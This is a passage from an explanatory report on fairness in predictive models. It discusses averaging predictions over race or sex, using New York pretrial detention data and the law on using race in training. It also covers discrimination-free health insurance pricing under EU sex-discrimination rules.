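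For example, suppose that half the restaurants in each group are downtown and half have a past violation. Each input then has the same distribution in both groups. But if the Asian restaurants with past violations are all downtown, and the non-Asian ones with past violations are all in the suburbs, the two groups may have no combination of location and violation history in common.

A better check is to fit a model that predicts group membership from all the other inputs together. Where its predictions are close to 0 or 1, one group is nearly absent. In the example with groups A and B, every prediction would be 0 or 1.

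Developers can also estimate how common each combination of inputs is within each group. *Exposing Disparities in Flood Adaptation for Equitable Future Interventions* (2023) does this for two sets of communities and makes predictions only where both estimates exceed a threshold. Choosing the threshold requires judgment, and the estimates become less reliable as the number of inputs grows.

### What to do when overlap is poor

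One option is to average only where the groups overlap. *Marginalization of Regression-Adjusted Treatment Effects in Indirect Comparisons with Limited Patient-Level Data* (2020) suggests that researchers may wish to restrict their conclusions this way when overlap is considerable. A health department could then inspect restaurants outside the overlap at a fixed frequency, as is already usual for full-service restaurants. But if most restaurants outside the overlap were Asian, the department would in effect have one rule for Asian restaurants and another for the rest. In the example with groups A and B, this option would leave no cases to average.

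Partial overlap reduces the error without removing it. If group A ranged from 0 to 6 and group B from 4 to 10, the tree that first splits by group would predict 4 at x = 2 and 8 at x = 8, with errors half as large as before.

A smoother model, such as a linear one, can estimate the direct effect where the groups overlap and apply that estimate elsewhere. This works if the direct effect is the same everywhere. *Mind the Gap* (2023) calls this kind of extrapolation generally unsatisfactory, because the model's form rather than the data drives the conclusions, but accepts it as a starting point. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives the example of doctors applying a model fitted to adults to 16-year-olds. The model can produce a prediction, but whether the prediction is valid depends on whether the assumed effect of age continues below 18.

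Small errors in slope also grow with distance. If noise led a linear model to estimate group B's slope as 1.1 instead of 1, its prediction for group B could still be exact at x = 8, in the middle of the group's range. The prediction at x = 2 would then be off by 0.6.

Developers can report the uncertainty, but standard methods tend to understate it. According to the 2020 paper on marginalization, the usual intervals from regression models do not include the uncertainty from extrapolating. In the invented example, the linear model fits perfectly, so its interval around the prediction of 3 would have zero width, even if the correct answer were 2.

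Intervals that are reliable on average can also fail for particular groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined a method for predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease that uses past errors to set the width of its intervals. The intervals covered the promised share of patients overall, but covered too few of the highest-risk patients in 57 of 68 checks. Coverage was about right on average for groups defined by sex, age, education and race. Developers can run the same check on their own subgroups, but it requires actual outcomes, so it cannot test combinations of inputs that never occur.

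For those combinations, developers can show how the answer changes with the assumption. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) multiplies an extrapolated effect by a factor k and repeats the analysis for different values of k. In the example with equal groups, the linear model's direct effect is 2. As k increases from 0 to 2, the averaged prediction rises from 2 to 4 at x = 2 and falls from 10 to 8 at x = 8. Matching the tree's predictions of 5 at x = 2 and 7 at x = 8 would require k = 3.

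A department could use these ranges to see which decisions depend on the extrapolation. It could confidently inspect the restaurant at x = 8 before the one at x = 2, since their ranges are far apart. Restaurants at x = 4 and x = 6 are harder to rank, because their predictions are 4 and 8 when k = 0 but both are 6 when k = 2.

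## Pretrial detention in New York: race used in training, withheld in prediction

Yang and Dobbie tested averaging on decisions about whether a person charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law at the time, a judge setting bail could consider only the risk that the defendant would not come back to court. Judges had little time to assess this risk, because the average arraignment (the first court appearance) lasted about six minutes.

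### Two ways to train with race

Yang and Dobbie separate estimation, in which a developer fits weights to past cases, from prediction, in which the developer applies those weights to a new defendant. They propose two algorithms that use race only in estimation.

The "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm is the averaged model: the developer trains with race included, then enters the population average of race for every new defendant.

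The "minorities-as-whites" algorithm never gives race a weight:

1. Remove everyone except white defendants from the past cases.
2. Fit a model to the remaining cases.
3. Apply its weights to all new defendants, whatever their race.

This white-only model predicts how often white defendants with the same inputs fail to appear. It is equivalent to the formula for a(x) with a mixing weight of 1 on white defendants and 0 on everyone else, when the full model can fit a separate pattern for each race. A developer could just as easily train a model on Black defendants and apply it to white ones. Yang and Dobbie prefer to train on white defendants because discrimination is less likely to have distorted their records.

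That argument works for discriminatory labels, such as clerks' false entries against Black defendants. A model trained only on white defendants excludes those entries, whereas averaging lets them affect everyone's score.

The white-only model works less well when the inputs are biased. Suppose police arrest Black residents so readily that a conviction is associated with a 10-point higher risk for Black defendants and a 20-point higher risk for white defendants. The model adds 20 points per conviction for both groups. Black defendants' records still reflect biased policing, and the model gives their convictions more weight than the evidence about Black defendants supports.

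Yang and Dobbie compare both algorithms with a third, "excluding-inputs", which deletes race and every input correlated with it. This removes direct and proxy effects, but in New York it would have left no inputs to predict with, because all the inputs they examined had a statistically significant correlation with race. With so many cases, even a weak correlation is significant. A developer could keep the weakly correlated inputs, but would have to choose a cutoff.

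If every input were removed, each defendant would get the same score, and a court that released half of them would have to choose at random. About 15% of those released would then miss court, compared with 8.4% under the averaged model. But random selection would detain Black defendants in proportion to their share of all defendants, which neither of the two proposed algorithms does.

### What the New York data show

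The data cover all 1,460,462 arraignments in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Yang and Dobbie kept cases of non-Hispanic Black and white men charged with a felony or misdemeanor. Of these, 379,048 had complete records and did not end at arraignment. The final sample is the 264,379 cases in which the defendant was released before trial, because only released defendants could miss court. Black men account for 200,499 of these cases, or 76%.

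In this sample, 16% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants failed to appear. Yang and Dobbie based their inputs on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool that omits race. They included age, past convictions, past failures to appear, the type of current charge and the average income in the county of arrest.

With those inputs held equal, the direct effect of race was 3.5 percentage points. The proxy effects were much smaller:

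| Input | Effect on risk, full model | Effect on risk, blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | −2.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Drunk-driving charge | −6.4 points | −7.2 points |
| Property charge | −1.3 points | −1.5 points |
| One more past felony conviction | −1.0 point | −0.8 points |
| One more past failure to appear | +2.4 points | +2.4 points |

The largest change is for drunk driving, a charge faced by 12% of the white defendants and 4% of the Black defendants. In a blind model, the charge partly stands in for being white, which lowers the score by an extra 0.8 points. Dividing 0.8 by the direct effect of race, 3.5, gives 0.23. By the omitted-variable formula, a defendant with this charge is therefore about 23 percentage points less likely to be Black than someone without it whose other inputs are the same.

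Yang and Dobbie then simulated courts that release a fixed share of defendants, starting with those at lowest predicted risk. The number of Black defendants detained can be calculated from the published Black share of those released. The table counts cases, so one person can appear more than once.

| Model | Black defendants detained, 50% released | 70% released | 90% released | Missed court, 50% released | 70% released | 90% released |
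|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 116,400 | 72,800 | 24,800 | 8.35% | 10.13% | 12.58% |
| Blind | 108,600 | 67,600 | 23,800 | 8.38% | 10.20% | 12.61% |
| Averaged | 107,400 | 66,900 | 23,600 | 8.40% | 10.23% | 12.60% |
| White-only | 107,600 | 67,700 | 23,300 | 8.42% | 10.29% | 12.90% |

Most of the reduction in Black defendants detained comes from leaving race out of the model. At a 50% release rate, the blind model detains 7,800 fewer Black defendants than the full model, and the averaged model detains 1,200 fewer still. Since the total number of detentions is fixed, the averaged model detains 1,200 more white defendants than the blind model, an increase of about 5%. Its advantage over the blind model almost disappears at a 90% release rate. At a 70% release rate, the white-only model detains slightly more Black defendants than the blind model.

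The increase in missed court dates is also small. Moving from the blind model to the averaged one at a 50% release rate adds about 26 failures to appear among 132,000 released defendants.

Yang and Dobbie report that, for the whole city, 3,500 more Black defendants would be released and there would be 76 more failures to appear. Both figures appear to be about twice what they should be. They match the differences in the table multiplied by all 379,048 cases, rather than by the roughly 190,000 defendants a court would release if it released half. The corrected figures would be around 1,700 and 38.

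The results also depend on what the model predicts. When Yang and Dobbie predicted rearrest before the end of the case, the white-only model released more than twice as many additional Black defendants as the averaged model did.

Every model here was trained on defendants whom judges had released. Judges may have noticed things that the data omit, such as a relative in the courtroom, so the models' predictions could be wrong for the kinds of people judges usually detain. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) develops tools for building bail algorithms when the outcomes of detained defendants are missing.

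That later work also uses a different definition of discrimination. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) compares equally qualified people of different races, which in bail decisions means defendants who would behave the same way if released. The averaged model can fail this test. Among the 100 invented defendants, those who would return to court score 0.47 on average if they are Black and 0.27 if they are white.

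### When the reference group changes the ranking

In an additive model like the New York one, changing the mixing weights moves every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Compared with setting everyone's race to white, setting it to Black adds 3.5 percentage points and using the population average adds 2.7. The shift doesn't affect who is released if a court releases the safest 50%, but it can if the court uses a fixed cut-off. For example, a court that detains everyone with a score above 15% would release a defendant who scores 13% with race set to white, but would detain the same defendant under the averaged model, which gives a score of 15.7%. If the developer changes the weights, the court has to move the cut-off by the same amount to keep its decisions the same.

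*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) builds that adjustment into a method called "train then mask". The developer fits a model with the protected attribute included, sets the attribute to the same value for everyone, and then adds whatever constant makes the yes-or-no decisions most accurate on held-out cases. The constant cancels the shift caused by the choice of reference group.

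Their definition of fairness determines when this is enough. They treat the full model's ranking of people within a group as correct, since everyone in the group has the same value of the protected attribute. A model has "latent discrimination" if it reverses that ranking for any two people in the same group. Proxy effects can cause such reversals in a blind model.

Train then mask avoids all such reversals if the full model is "separable", meaning that the inputs other than race combine into a single index that ranks people the same way in every group. A logistic model without interactions between race and other inputs is separable, so its ranking does not depend on the reference group or the mixing weights.

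Without separability, the reference group can decide who goes to jail. Suppose the full model estimates these risks for two invented sets of inputs, P and Q:

| Inputs | If white | If Black | Average with 76% weight on Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 20% | 17.6% |
| Q | 14% | 12% | 12.5% |

A court that uses the white pattern would detain a defendant with inputs Q before one with inputs P. A court that uses the Black pattern or the population average would detain the one with inputs P first. The order changes when the weight on Black defendants passes one third. No single ranking can agree with the full model for both groups. Ghili and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stricter version of their definition, a fair model exists only if the full model is separable.

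The New York results contain reversals of this kind. Compared with the remaining charges, such as gambling or public order offenses, a property charge lowers the predicted risk by 1.3 points in the averaged model but raises it by 2.6 points in the white-only model. Two defendants who differ only in this respect therefore swap places in the risk ranking. Some defendants who differ in age and history also swap places. If one man is ten years older than another and has one more past failure to appear, his predicted risk is 0.2 points lower with the averaged weights (−2.6 + 2.4) but 1.6 points higher with the white-only weights (−1.2 + 2.8).

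Training only on white defendants is a bigger change than setting everyone's race to white in an additive model. The additive model still learns its weights from both groups, and most of the New York cases involve Black defendants. Training only on white defendants discards three quarters of the data and relies on the pattern in the remaining quarter holding for everyone.

Ghili and colleagues also tested train then mask on records from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Their longer preprint, *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018), reports results for 3,537 Black and 2,378 white people. With a linear classifier, the gap between the groups' rates of favorable predictions was 35 points for the full model, 22 for the blind model and 20 after masking. As in New York, most of the reduction came from removing race from the inputs. Accuracy was between 76% and 77% for all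 three models.

Masking had a larger effect on a census data set, where the task was to predict who earns over $50,000 and the protected attribute was sex. Omitting sex left a gap of 16.3 points, while masking it left 9.2 points with almost the same accuracy. A neural network, which is not separable, did worse on the within-group test. In the COMPAS data, the masked network still reversed 7.6% of the pairs of people in the same group, compared with 9.5% for the blind network.

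Some machine-learning methods cause another problem because they select inputs automatically. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection from the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who used the lasso, a form of regression that drops inputs which add little to the prediction. Race stayed in the model for some random samples of the data and dropped out for others. When race drops out, the remaining inputs can carry its proxy effects, and averaging over race changes nothing.

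Yang and Dobbie suggest subtracting from each input the part that race predicts and giving the algorithm only what remains. This can solve the problem in training, but it creates another in prediction. White defendants in New York had 1.09 past misdemeanor convictions on average, and Black defendants had 2.29. A defendant with two convictions would therefore enter the model as +0.91 if white and −0.29 if Black. The developer would need to know each new defendant's race, and defendants with identical records could get different scores. Training on only white defendants avoids this, as does forcing the algorithm to keep race as an input.

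### Detaining the lower-risk defendant

The main objection to averaging is that it can lead a court to detain the safer of two defendants. This can happen because averaged scores are not calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score miss court at different rates. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes calibration as the dominant fairness standard for risk scores. Ghili and colleagues acknowledge that no method for removing proxy effects, including their own, meets that standard.

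In the New York estimates, the averaged model overstates the full model's estimate of risk by 2.7 points for white defendants and understates it by 0.8 points for Black defendants. If the court again detains everyone who scores above 15%, it will jail a white defendant with a full-model estimate of 13%, who scores 15.7%, and release a Black defendant with a full-model estimate of 15.5%, who scores 14.7%.

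In effect, the court detains white defendants whose estimated risk exceeds 12.3% and Black defendants whose estimated risk exceeds 15.8%. A court that used the full model and deliberately set those two cut-offs would detain the same people.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains why this could be unfair as well as inaccurate. A well-chosen cut-off balances the harm of jailing someone who would have returned to court against the harm of releasing someone who will not. If those harms are the same for both groups, the cut-off on actual risk should be the same too. A miscalibrated score shifts that cut-off for one or both groups, for no reason related to the interests of the people concerned.

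In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) conclude that courts should often use the most accurate risk estimates available, even if these require protected attributes, and treat people with similar risks alike. Their main example is sex. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to go on to commit a violent crime, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk and can lead to harsher decisions. For this reason, Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use separate tools for women.

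Averaging over sex would not help these women. Suppose that, among defendants with a given criminal history, the risk is 20% for men and 10% for women, and 80% are men. The averaged score is 18% for everyone with that history. A court with a 15% cut-off would therefore detain the women, although their risk is only 10%. A blind model would do the same if no other input revealed sex. If some inputs did, the model would partly correct the women's scores, and averaging would remove that correction.

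Yang and Dobbie accept a loss of accuracy in their algorithms for the sake of equal treatment. They think a Black defendant should not get a higher score than a white defendant with the same record just because other Black defendants missed court more often. Their article describes how Virginia's sentencing commission took the same view when it developed its risk tool. The commission found that race was highly predictive of reoffending but left it out because race was "standing in" for things that are hard to measure, such as poverty, poor schools and limited job opportunities.

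In New York, using the averaged model instead of the full one at a 50% release rate would add only about 66 failures to appear among 132,000 released defendants. It would also mean 9,000 fewer Black defendants and 9,000 more white defendants in jail. The number of failures barely changes because the defendants who trade places are close to the cut-off and have similar risks. But each additional white detainee could object that the court released someone whose risk, by its own best estimate, was higher than his.

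Calibration isn't enough reason to prefer the full model either. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lender could score applicants only by neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history. Even if those scores were perfectly calibrated, the lender could use them to deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants in risky neighborhoods. A calibrated court score could likewise hide differences between individuals.

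The reply is more convincing for race than for sex. If it is wrong to raise a Black man's score because of what other Black men did, it is also wrong to lower a woman's score because of what other women did. Someone who wants averaging for race but separate tools for women needs a further reason to treat the two attributes differently. One possible reason is that American courts and police have a long record of discriminating against Black people, but that reason is based on past injustice rather than equal treatment.

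### The law on using race in training

When a government classifies people by race, courts usually apply strict scrutiny under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few policies pass this test, which helps explain why designers of court tools leave race out.

Yang and Dobbie argue that training with race should not trigger strict scrutiny. The Equal Protection Clause is meant to stop governments from treating people differently because of their race, and changing only a defendant's race would not change his score under their algorithms. They add that courts have let officials consider race without strict scrutiny in some settings, such as the census and police descriptions of suspects. They also argue that the algorithms fit a rival reading of the clause, which focuses on whether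 a policy keeps a disadvantaged group in a subordinate position.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, disagree. They say that the averaging procedure "explicitly discriminates" by group to prevent the effects of discrimination. In 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of no government that used either algorithm. Pennsylvania had come close. In a 2016 report, its sentencing commission left race and county out of a proposed risk scale but controlled for both when estimating the weights on other factors.

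Yang and Dobbie are more doubtful about using the full model with a separate cut-off for each race, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have suggested. They like it statistically but expect courts to see it as unequal treatment. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' exam after no Black candidate qualified for immediate promotion. Yet in an additive model, separate cut-offs can produce exactly the same detentions as averaging, so the legal case for averaging depends on how courts decide whom to detain.

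In June 2023, the Supreme Court made the use of race harder to defend when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The majority reasoned that because places are limited, favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. Outside university admissions, it listed only two interests that the Court had accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

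More accurate predictions are not on that list, so a court tool that adds 3.5 points to a defendant's score for being Black would be very hard to defend. The averaged model is in a stronger position because it never classifies the defendant by race. *Race-Aware Algorithms* criticizes scholars who defend race-conscious design as a form of affirmative action, because that defense assumes that the design discriminates against white people and needs a justification. After the 2023 ruling, an affirmative action defense is much less likely to succeed, so supporters of averaging need to show that it does not discriminate.

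The admissions case did not concern statistical models. Supporters of the averaged model could cite the majority's insistence on treating each applicant as an individual, while opponents could cite its warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly" and point to the two effective cut-offs. A city's motives would also matter, because adopting the model to remove race from the weights is easier to defend than adopting it to release more Black defendants.

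Even the second motive might not make the approach unlawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a decision that upheld a new admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. The school board had wanted a more diverse student body, but the people choosing students did not know any applicant's race. Declining to hear a case does not set a national precedent, so other courts could decide differently.

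Federal policy since 2025 has reduced the pressure to correct blind models. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which prohibit practices that harm one group without sufficient justification, even unintentionally. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability, with immediate effect, from its regulations for recipients of federal funds, including many state and local justice agencies.

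The department had also warned these recipients in July 2025 against choosing neutral criteria for their correlation with race. Averaging does the reverse by removing the part of each input's weight that comes from its correlation with race. A cautious agency may still prefer a blind model so that it can say race played no part at any stage.

New York's 2019 bail reform requires risk tools to be free of bias based on race, sex and other protected attributes, and requires officials to validate their predictive accuracy. A blind model that gives extra credit for a drunk-driving charge because the charge is more common among white defendants could be challenged under the first requirement. Averaging would remove the grounds for that challenge, but a validation study that checked Black and white defendants separately would find the averaged model's scores too low for one group and too high for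 the other.

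## A health insurance price: the formula, the weights and the total premium

American courts have not settled whether a risk tool may use race in training but not in prediction. European insurance law is clearer about sex. An insurer can record a customer's sex and use it in its own calculations, but it cannot charge men and women different prices because of it. Averaging predictions over sex is one way to use the information and still follow this rule, and actuaries have studied how it affects individual prices and the insurer's total income.

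### European law on pricing by sex

The EU's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) covers private, voluntary insurance but not workplace pensions. In new contracts, the use of sex as a factor "shall not result in differences in individuals' premiums and benefits". The directive originally let member states exempt types of insurance where reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, and all of them allowed different prices for at least one type. In the *Test-Achats* case in March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exemption because it had no time limit, which the court considered incompatible with equal treatment. The ban has applied to all new contracts since 21 December 2012.

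The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) still allow insurers to collect data on sex and use it to set reserves, price reinsurance and monitor their mix of customers. Medical underwriters can also consider sex when they interpret other facts, such as a family history of breast cancer, which means something different for a woman than for a man. Training a full model and averaging its predictions over sex appears to fit within these limits, because a man and a woman whose other inputs are the same pay the same price.

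The directive also bans indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. An insurer can justify such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The European Commission concludes that insurers may use factors correlated with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". Car insurers can charge more for a larger engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but they cannot charge by the driver's size or weight.

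This test determines whether an insurer may use a factor, but not how much the insurer may charge for it, and proxy effects arise in the amount charged.

In *Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) find two separate ideas in the directive's definition: other inputs should not act as proxies for sex, and prices should not put either sex at a disadvantage. Averaging addresses only the first. Lindholm and colleagues (2022) say that the adjustment may be legally unnecessary if neither sex is at a disadvantage. If averaged prices do put one sex at a disadvantage, the insurer may still have to justify them.

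### The health insurance example

The 2022 article calls the averaged price the "discrimination-free price" and illustrates it with an invented health insurer. The protected attribute is sex, and the other inputs are age and smoking. Smokers make up 30% of customers. Women make up 45% of all customers, 80% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. Age is unrelated to sex or smoking.

The example has three kinds of claim. The expected number of each per customer is:

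- Childbirth: 0.22 for women aged 20 to 40, and practically zero for everyone else
- Cancer: exp(−2 + 0.004 × age + 0.1 if a smoker + 0.2 if a woman)
- Other conditions: exp(−2 + 0.01 × age)

Lindholm and colleagues give the cost of a claim in abstract units. If one unit is €1,000, a childbirth claim costs €500, a cancer claim €900 and any other claim €100.

The expected cost for a 30-year-old woman who smokes is €315, made up of €112 for childbirth, €185 for cancer and €18 for other conditions. For a man of the same age who smokes, the total is €170. The blind price weights the woman's cost at 80%, the share of smokers who are women, and comes to €286. The averaged price weights it at 45%, the share of all customers who are women, and comes to €235. The other prices in this table are calculated the same way.

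| Customer | Full price, woman | Full price, man | Blind price | Averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, smoker | €315 | €170 | €286 | €235 |
| Age 30, non-smoker | €298 | €156 | €198 | €219 |
| Age 60, smoker | €234 | €196 | €226 | €213 |
| Age 60, non-smoker | €214 | €180 | €190 | €195 |

At age 30, smoking raises expected costs by €18 for a woman and €14 for a man. The averaged price adds €16 for smoking, while the blind price adds €88. Of that €88, €56 is the cost of childbirth, which smoking does not affect in this example. Smoking would pass the Commission's test as a true risk factor, yet under the blind price young smokers pay a surcharge of more than five times the average cost of smoking.

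The proxy effect can also hide the cost of smoking. In a second case from Lindholm and colleagues, women are only 20% of smokers. The blind price at age 30 would then be €199 for a smoker and €235 for a non-smoker, so smokers would pay less. The averaged prices would be the same as in the first case.

Under a separate rule in the directive, childbirth costs must not lead to differences in individuals' premiums. According to its preamble, these costs should not fall on one sex only. At age 30, the blind price includes €89 for childbirth if the customer smokes and €33 if not. The averaged price includes €50 for everyone aged 20 to 40, men included, and nothing for anyone else. The averaged price shares the cost between the sexes but still makes premiums differ by age, which a strict reading of the rule might not allow.

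A real insurer has to estimate these costs from data. Lindholm and colleagues simulated 100,000 customers and trained three small neural networks, one for each kind of claim, without specifying any patterns in advance. The networks reproduced the pattern that only women aged 20 to 40 made childbirth claims, and the averaged prices were close to the true ones. The networks also showed slight effects of sex and smoking on other conditions, but these were noise. Networks trained without sex as an input predicted more childbirth claims for smokers.

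The researchers then tried a generalized linear model, the standard tool in insurance pricing. It predicts the logarithm of the expected number of claims as a weighted sum of age, smoking and sex. This works for cancer and other conditions, but it cannot represent a cost, such as childbirth, that arises only for women between two ages. The estimated prices were poor, although averaging still removed the proxy effect from them, so a "discrimination-free" price can still be inaccurate. For example, if a model spreads childbirth costs over women of all ages, 60-year-old men will pay some of those costs after averaging.

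### When the averaged price is a causal effect

Under some extra assumptions, the averaged price for a smoker is also what the average cost would be if everyone in the portfolio smoked. We can't use the average cost of actual smokers for this, because most of them are women. In causal inference, making everyone smoke is an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets everyone's smoking status and leaves their sex unchanged.

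Lindholm and colleagues start from a diagram in which sex can affect smoking, and both can affect health costs. The joint probability of cost, smoking and sex then splits into three parts:

p(y, x, d) = p(y | x, d) · p(x | d) · p(d)

The middle part describes how smoking depends on sex. An intervention removes it, because something other than sex now determines who smokes. Averaging over sex with the remaining parts gives

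E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | x, d] · P(d), summed over all values of d

This is the averaged price with population shares as the mixing weights. Other weights would give the effect in a population with a different mix of men and women.

The causal reading requires that no unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the cost. Suppose heavy drinkers are more likely to smoke and also get more cancer, but the insurer has no data on drinking. The averaged surcharge for smoking would include part of the cost of drinking and overstate what smoking itself adds to the cost.

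Insurers rarely meet this requirement because, as Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 article, they seldom observe all the risk factors or fully understand how these affect one another. Car insurers that sell directly to customers typically use more than 50 inputs, which makes a reliable causal diagram hard to draw. Averaging still removes the proxy effect when the requirement isn't met. An insurer could instead keep only the inputs known to affect claims directly, but that would probably leave it with fewer inputs and less accurate prices.

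### Why premiums can fall short of claims

Averaging can leave an insurer with too little money to pay claims. In the simulated health portfolio, the predicted cost was €205.40 per customer and the averaged price brought in €205.00, a shortfall of only 0.2%. The shortfall can be much larger if the protected attribute matters more for some customers than for others.

Suppose customers with x = 1 and d = 1 cost 200 each, and all others cost 100. The first group makes up 40% of the portfolio. Another 40% have x = 0 and d = 0, and the two remaining combinations account for 10% each. The average cost is 140.

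Half the customers belong to each group, so the averaged price is 100 for those with x = 0 and 150 for those with x = 1. Half the customers pay each price, so the insurer collects an average of 125, which is 15 less than the average cost. The causal formula helps explain the gap. If x and d were unrelated, only 25% of customers would be in the expensive category, and the average cost would be 125.

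Lindholm and colleagues describe three ways to make up the difference. The insurer can add the same amount to every price, multiply every price by the same factor, or change the mixing weights. The table applies each to the example.

| Method | Price if x = 0 | Price if x = 1 | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind price | 100 | 180 | 140 |
| Averaged price | 100 | 150 | 125 |
| Averaged price plus 15 | 115 | 165 | 140 |
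| Averaged price times 1.12 | 112 | 168 | 140 |
| Averaged price with 80% weight on d = 1 | 100 | 180 | 140 |

Adding 15 keeps the difference between the two prices at 50. If averaging had brought in too much money, the insurer would have to subtract from every price, which could make the lowest ones negative. Multiplying avoids negative prices and keeps the second price at 1.5 times the first. With either method, customers with x = 0 pay more than 100, although each of them costs the insurer exactly 100, whichever group they belong to.

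Changing the weights avoids this overcharge by collecting the whole shortfall from customers with x = 1, but it also reproduces the blind prices exactly. The price still meets the formal definition of the averaged model because the new weights are the same for everyone. However, the insurer chose the 80% by looking at how often x and d occur together among its customers, which is the information that averaging was supposed to keep out.

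The corrected price therefore fails the earlier test of proxy discrimination, which compares two insurers whose customers behave identically. If x and d were unrelated at the second insurer, it would need no correction and would charge 150 for x = 1, while the first insurer charges 180. Additive and multiplicative corrections also make the two insurers' prices differ, because the first insurer has higher total costs to cover. But they preserve the differences and ratios, respectively, between customers' prices, so the correlation between x and d affects only the general price level.

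When the shortfall is small, changing the weights does little harm. Lindholm and colleagues also give a table of 589 policyholders with 112 claims, of which averaged prices would cover 110.77. Raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% closes the shortfall. In the simulated health portfolio, an increase from 45.05% to 45.64% was enough, and prices barely changed.

Sometimes no choice of weights makes the total premium equal the total cost. Suppose that customers with x = 0 and d = 0 also cost 200. The average cost is then 180, but averaged prices bring in 150 per customer whatever the weights, because any change in the weights that raises one price lowers the other by the same amount.

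With more than two groups, many sets of weights may restore the balance. Lindholm and colleagues suggest the one closest to population shares, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The formula is

P∗(d) = P(d) · exp(β · ζ(d)) / C

Here ζ(d) is the average price if every customer belonged to group d, and C makes the weights add up to 1. The insurer adjusts β until total premiums match total expected claims. If premiums would otherwise fall short, β is positive and the more expensive groups get more weight. Customers whose full price depends heavily on the protected attribute then pay most of the extra premium.

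All these corrections require the insurer to estimate total claims with the full model. Lindholm and colleagues defend this by arguing that discrimination can occur only when the insurer divides the total among individuals. The Commission's guidelines similarly allow insurers to use sex at the aggregate level.

### Choosing the mixing weights

In New York's additive model, changing the weights moved every score by the same amount. In the health example, the weights also affect how much young customers pay relative to old ones. Raising the weight on women by 10 percentage points adds about €14 to the price at age 30, where childbirth makes the sexes differ most, but less than €4 at age 60.

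Population shares are the usual weights, but an insurer still has to choose the population. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, point out that an insurer's current customers may differ from the people who will be offered its prices. The insurer needs to cover its own customers' claims, while a regulator may want to judge fairness for the wider group. If half of that wider group were women, the averaged price would rise from €219 to €227 for a 30-year-old non-smoker and from €195 to €197 for a 60-year-old non-smoker.

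Using national shares would prevent insurers with identical risk estimates from charging different prices just because one has more female customers. But an insurer with an unusually high share of women would then collect too little and need a correction. Using its own shares reduces that problem but makes a new customer's price depend on who has already joined.

An insurer could also put all the weight on the group with the higher cost. This would be the safest choice financially, but a 30-year-old man who smokes would pay €315 for cover that costs €170. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* allows for a "socially justified prior", meaning weights chosen on social grounds instead of taken from the data. A regulator could use such weights to decide openly how men and women should share costs, although insurers would still have to check that total premiums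 covered total costs.

### Cross-subsidy and customer selection

When prices differ from known risk, some customers pay part of other customers' costs. In the table of 589 policyholders, women account for 53.6% of claims. They would pay 47.8% of the total under blind prices and 45.7% under averaged prices, with men paying the rest.

Whether this is fair depends on what insurance is for. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) contrasts actuarial fairness (charging each person close to their expected cost) with solidarity (sharing costs across groups). It cites evidence that the public accepts some cross-subsidy as long as prices broadly reflect risk.

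Cross-subsidies can also drive customers away. A 30-year-old man who doesn't smoke costs the insurer €156 but pays an averaged price of €219, so he may go without insurance. If enough men do the same, the average cost of the remaining customers rises. Any ban on pricing by sex creates this risk, which economists call adverse selection.

Averaging also puts an insurer at risk of losing customers to competitors, because averaged prices differ from the average cost of customers with the same inputs. At age 30, smokers cost an average of €286 and pay €235, so the insurer loses €51 on each smoker and gains €21 on each non-smoker. A competitor with blind prices could attract the non-smokers by charging them €198. The first insurer would be left with the smokers and would have to raise their price to €286 to break even. In a competitive market, one insurer may therefore be unable to keep averaging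 unless the others do too.

A rule that applied to all insurers would stop this kind of undercutting, but insurers would still profit from attracting men. The guidelines allow them to aim advertising at one sex to influence their mix of customers, although they generally cannot refuse someone because of sex.

Lindholm and colleagues raise selection as an open question and do not estimate its size. They also mention that equal prices could make driving less safe overall by making car insurance cheaper for men, who are the more dangerous drivers. Insurers could respond by basing prices on how people drive, using devices that record speed and braking. That would reduce the need for sex as a predictor but raise privacy concerns.

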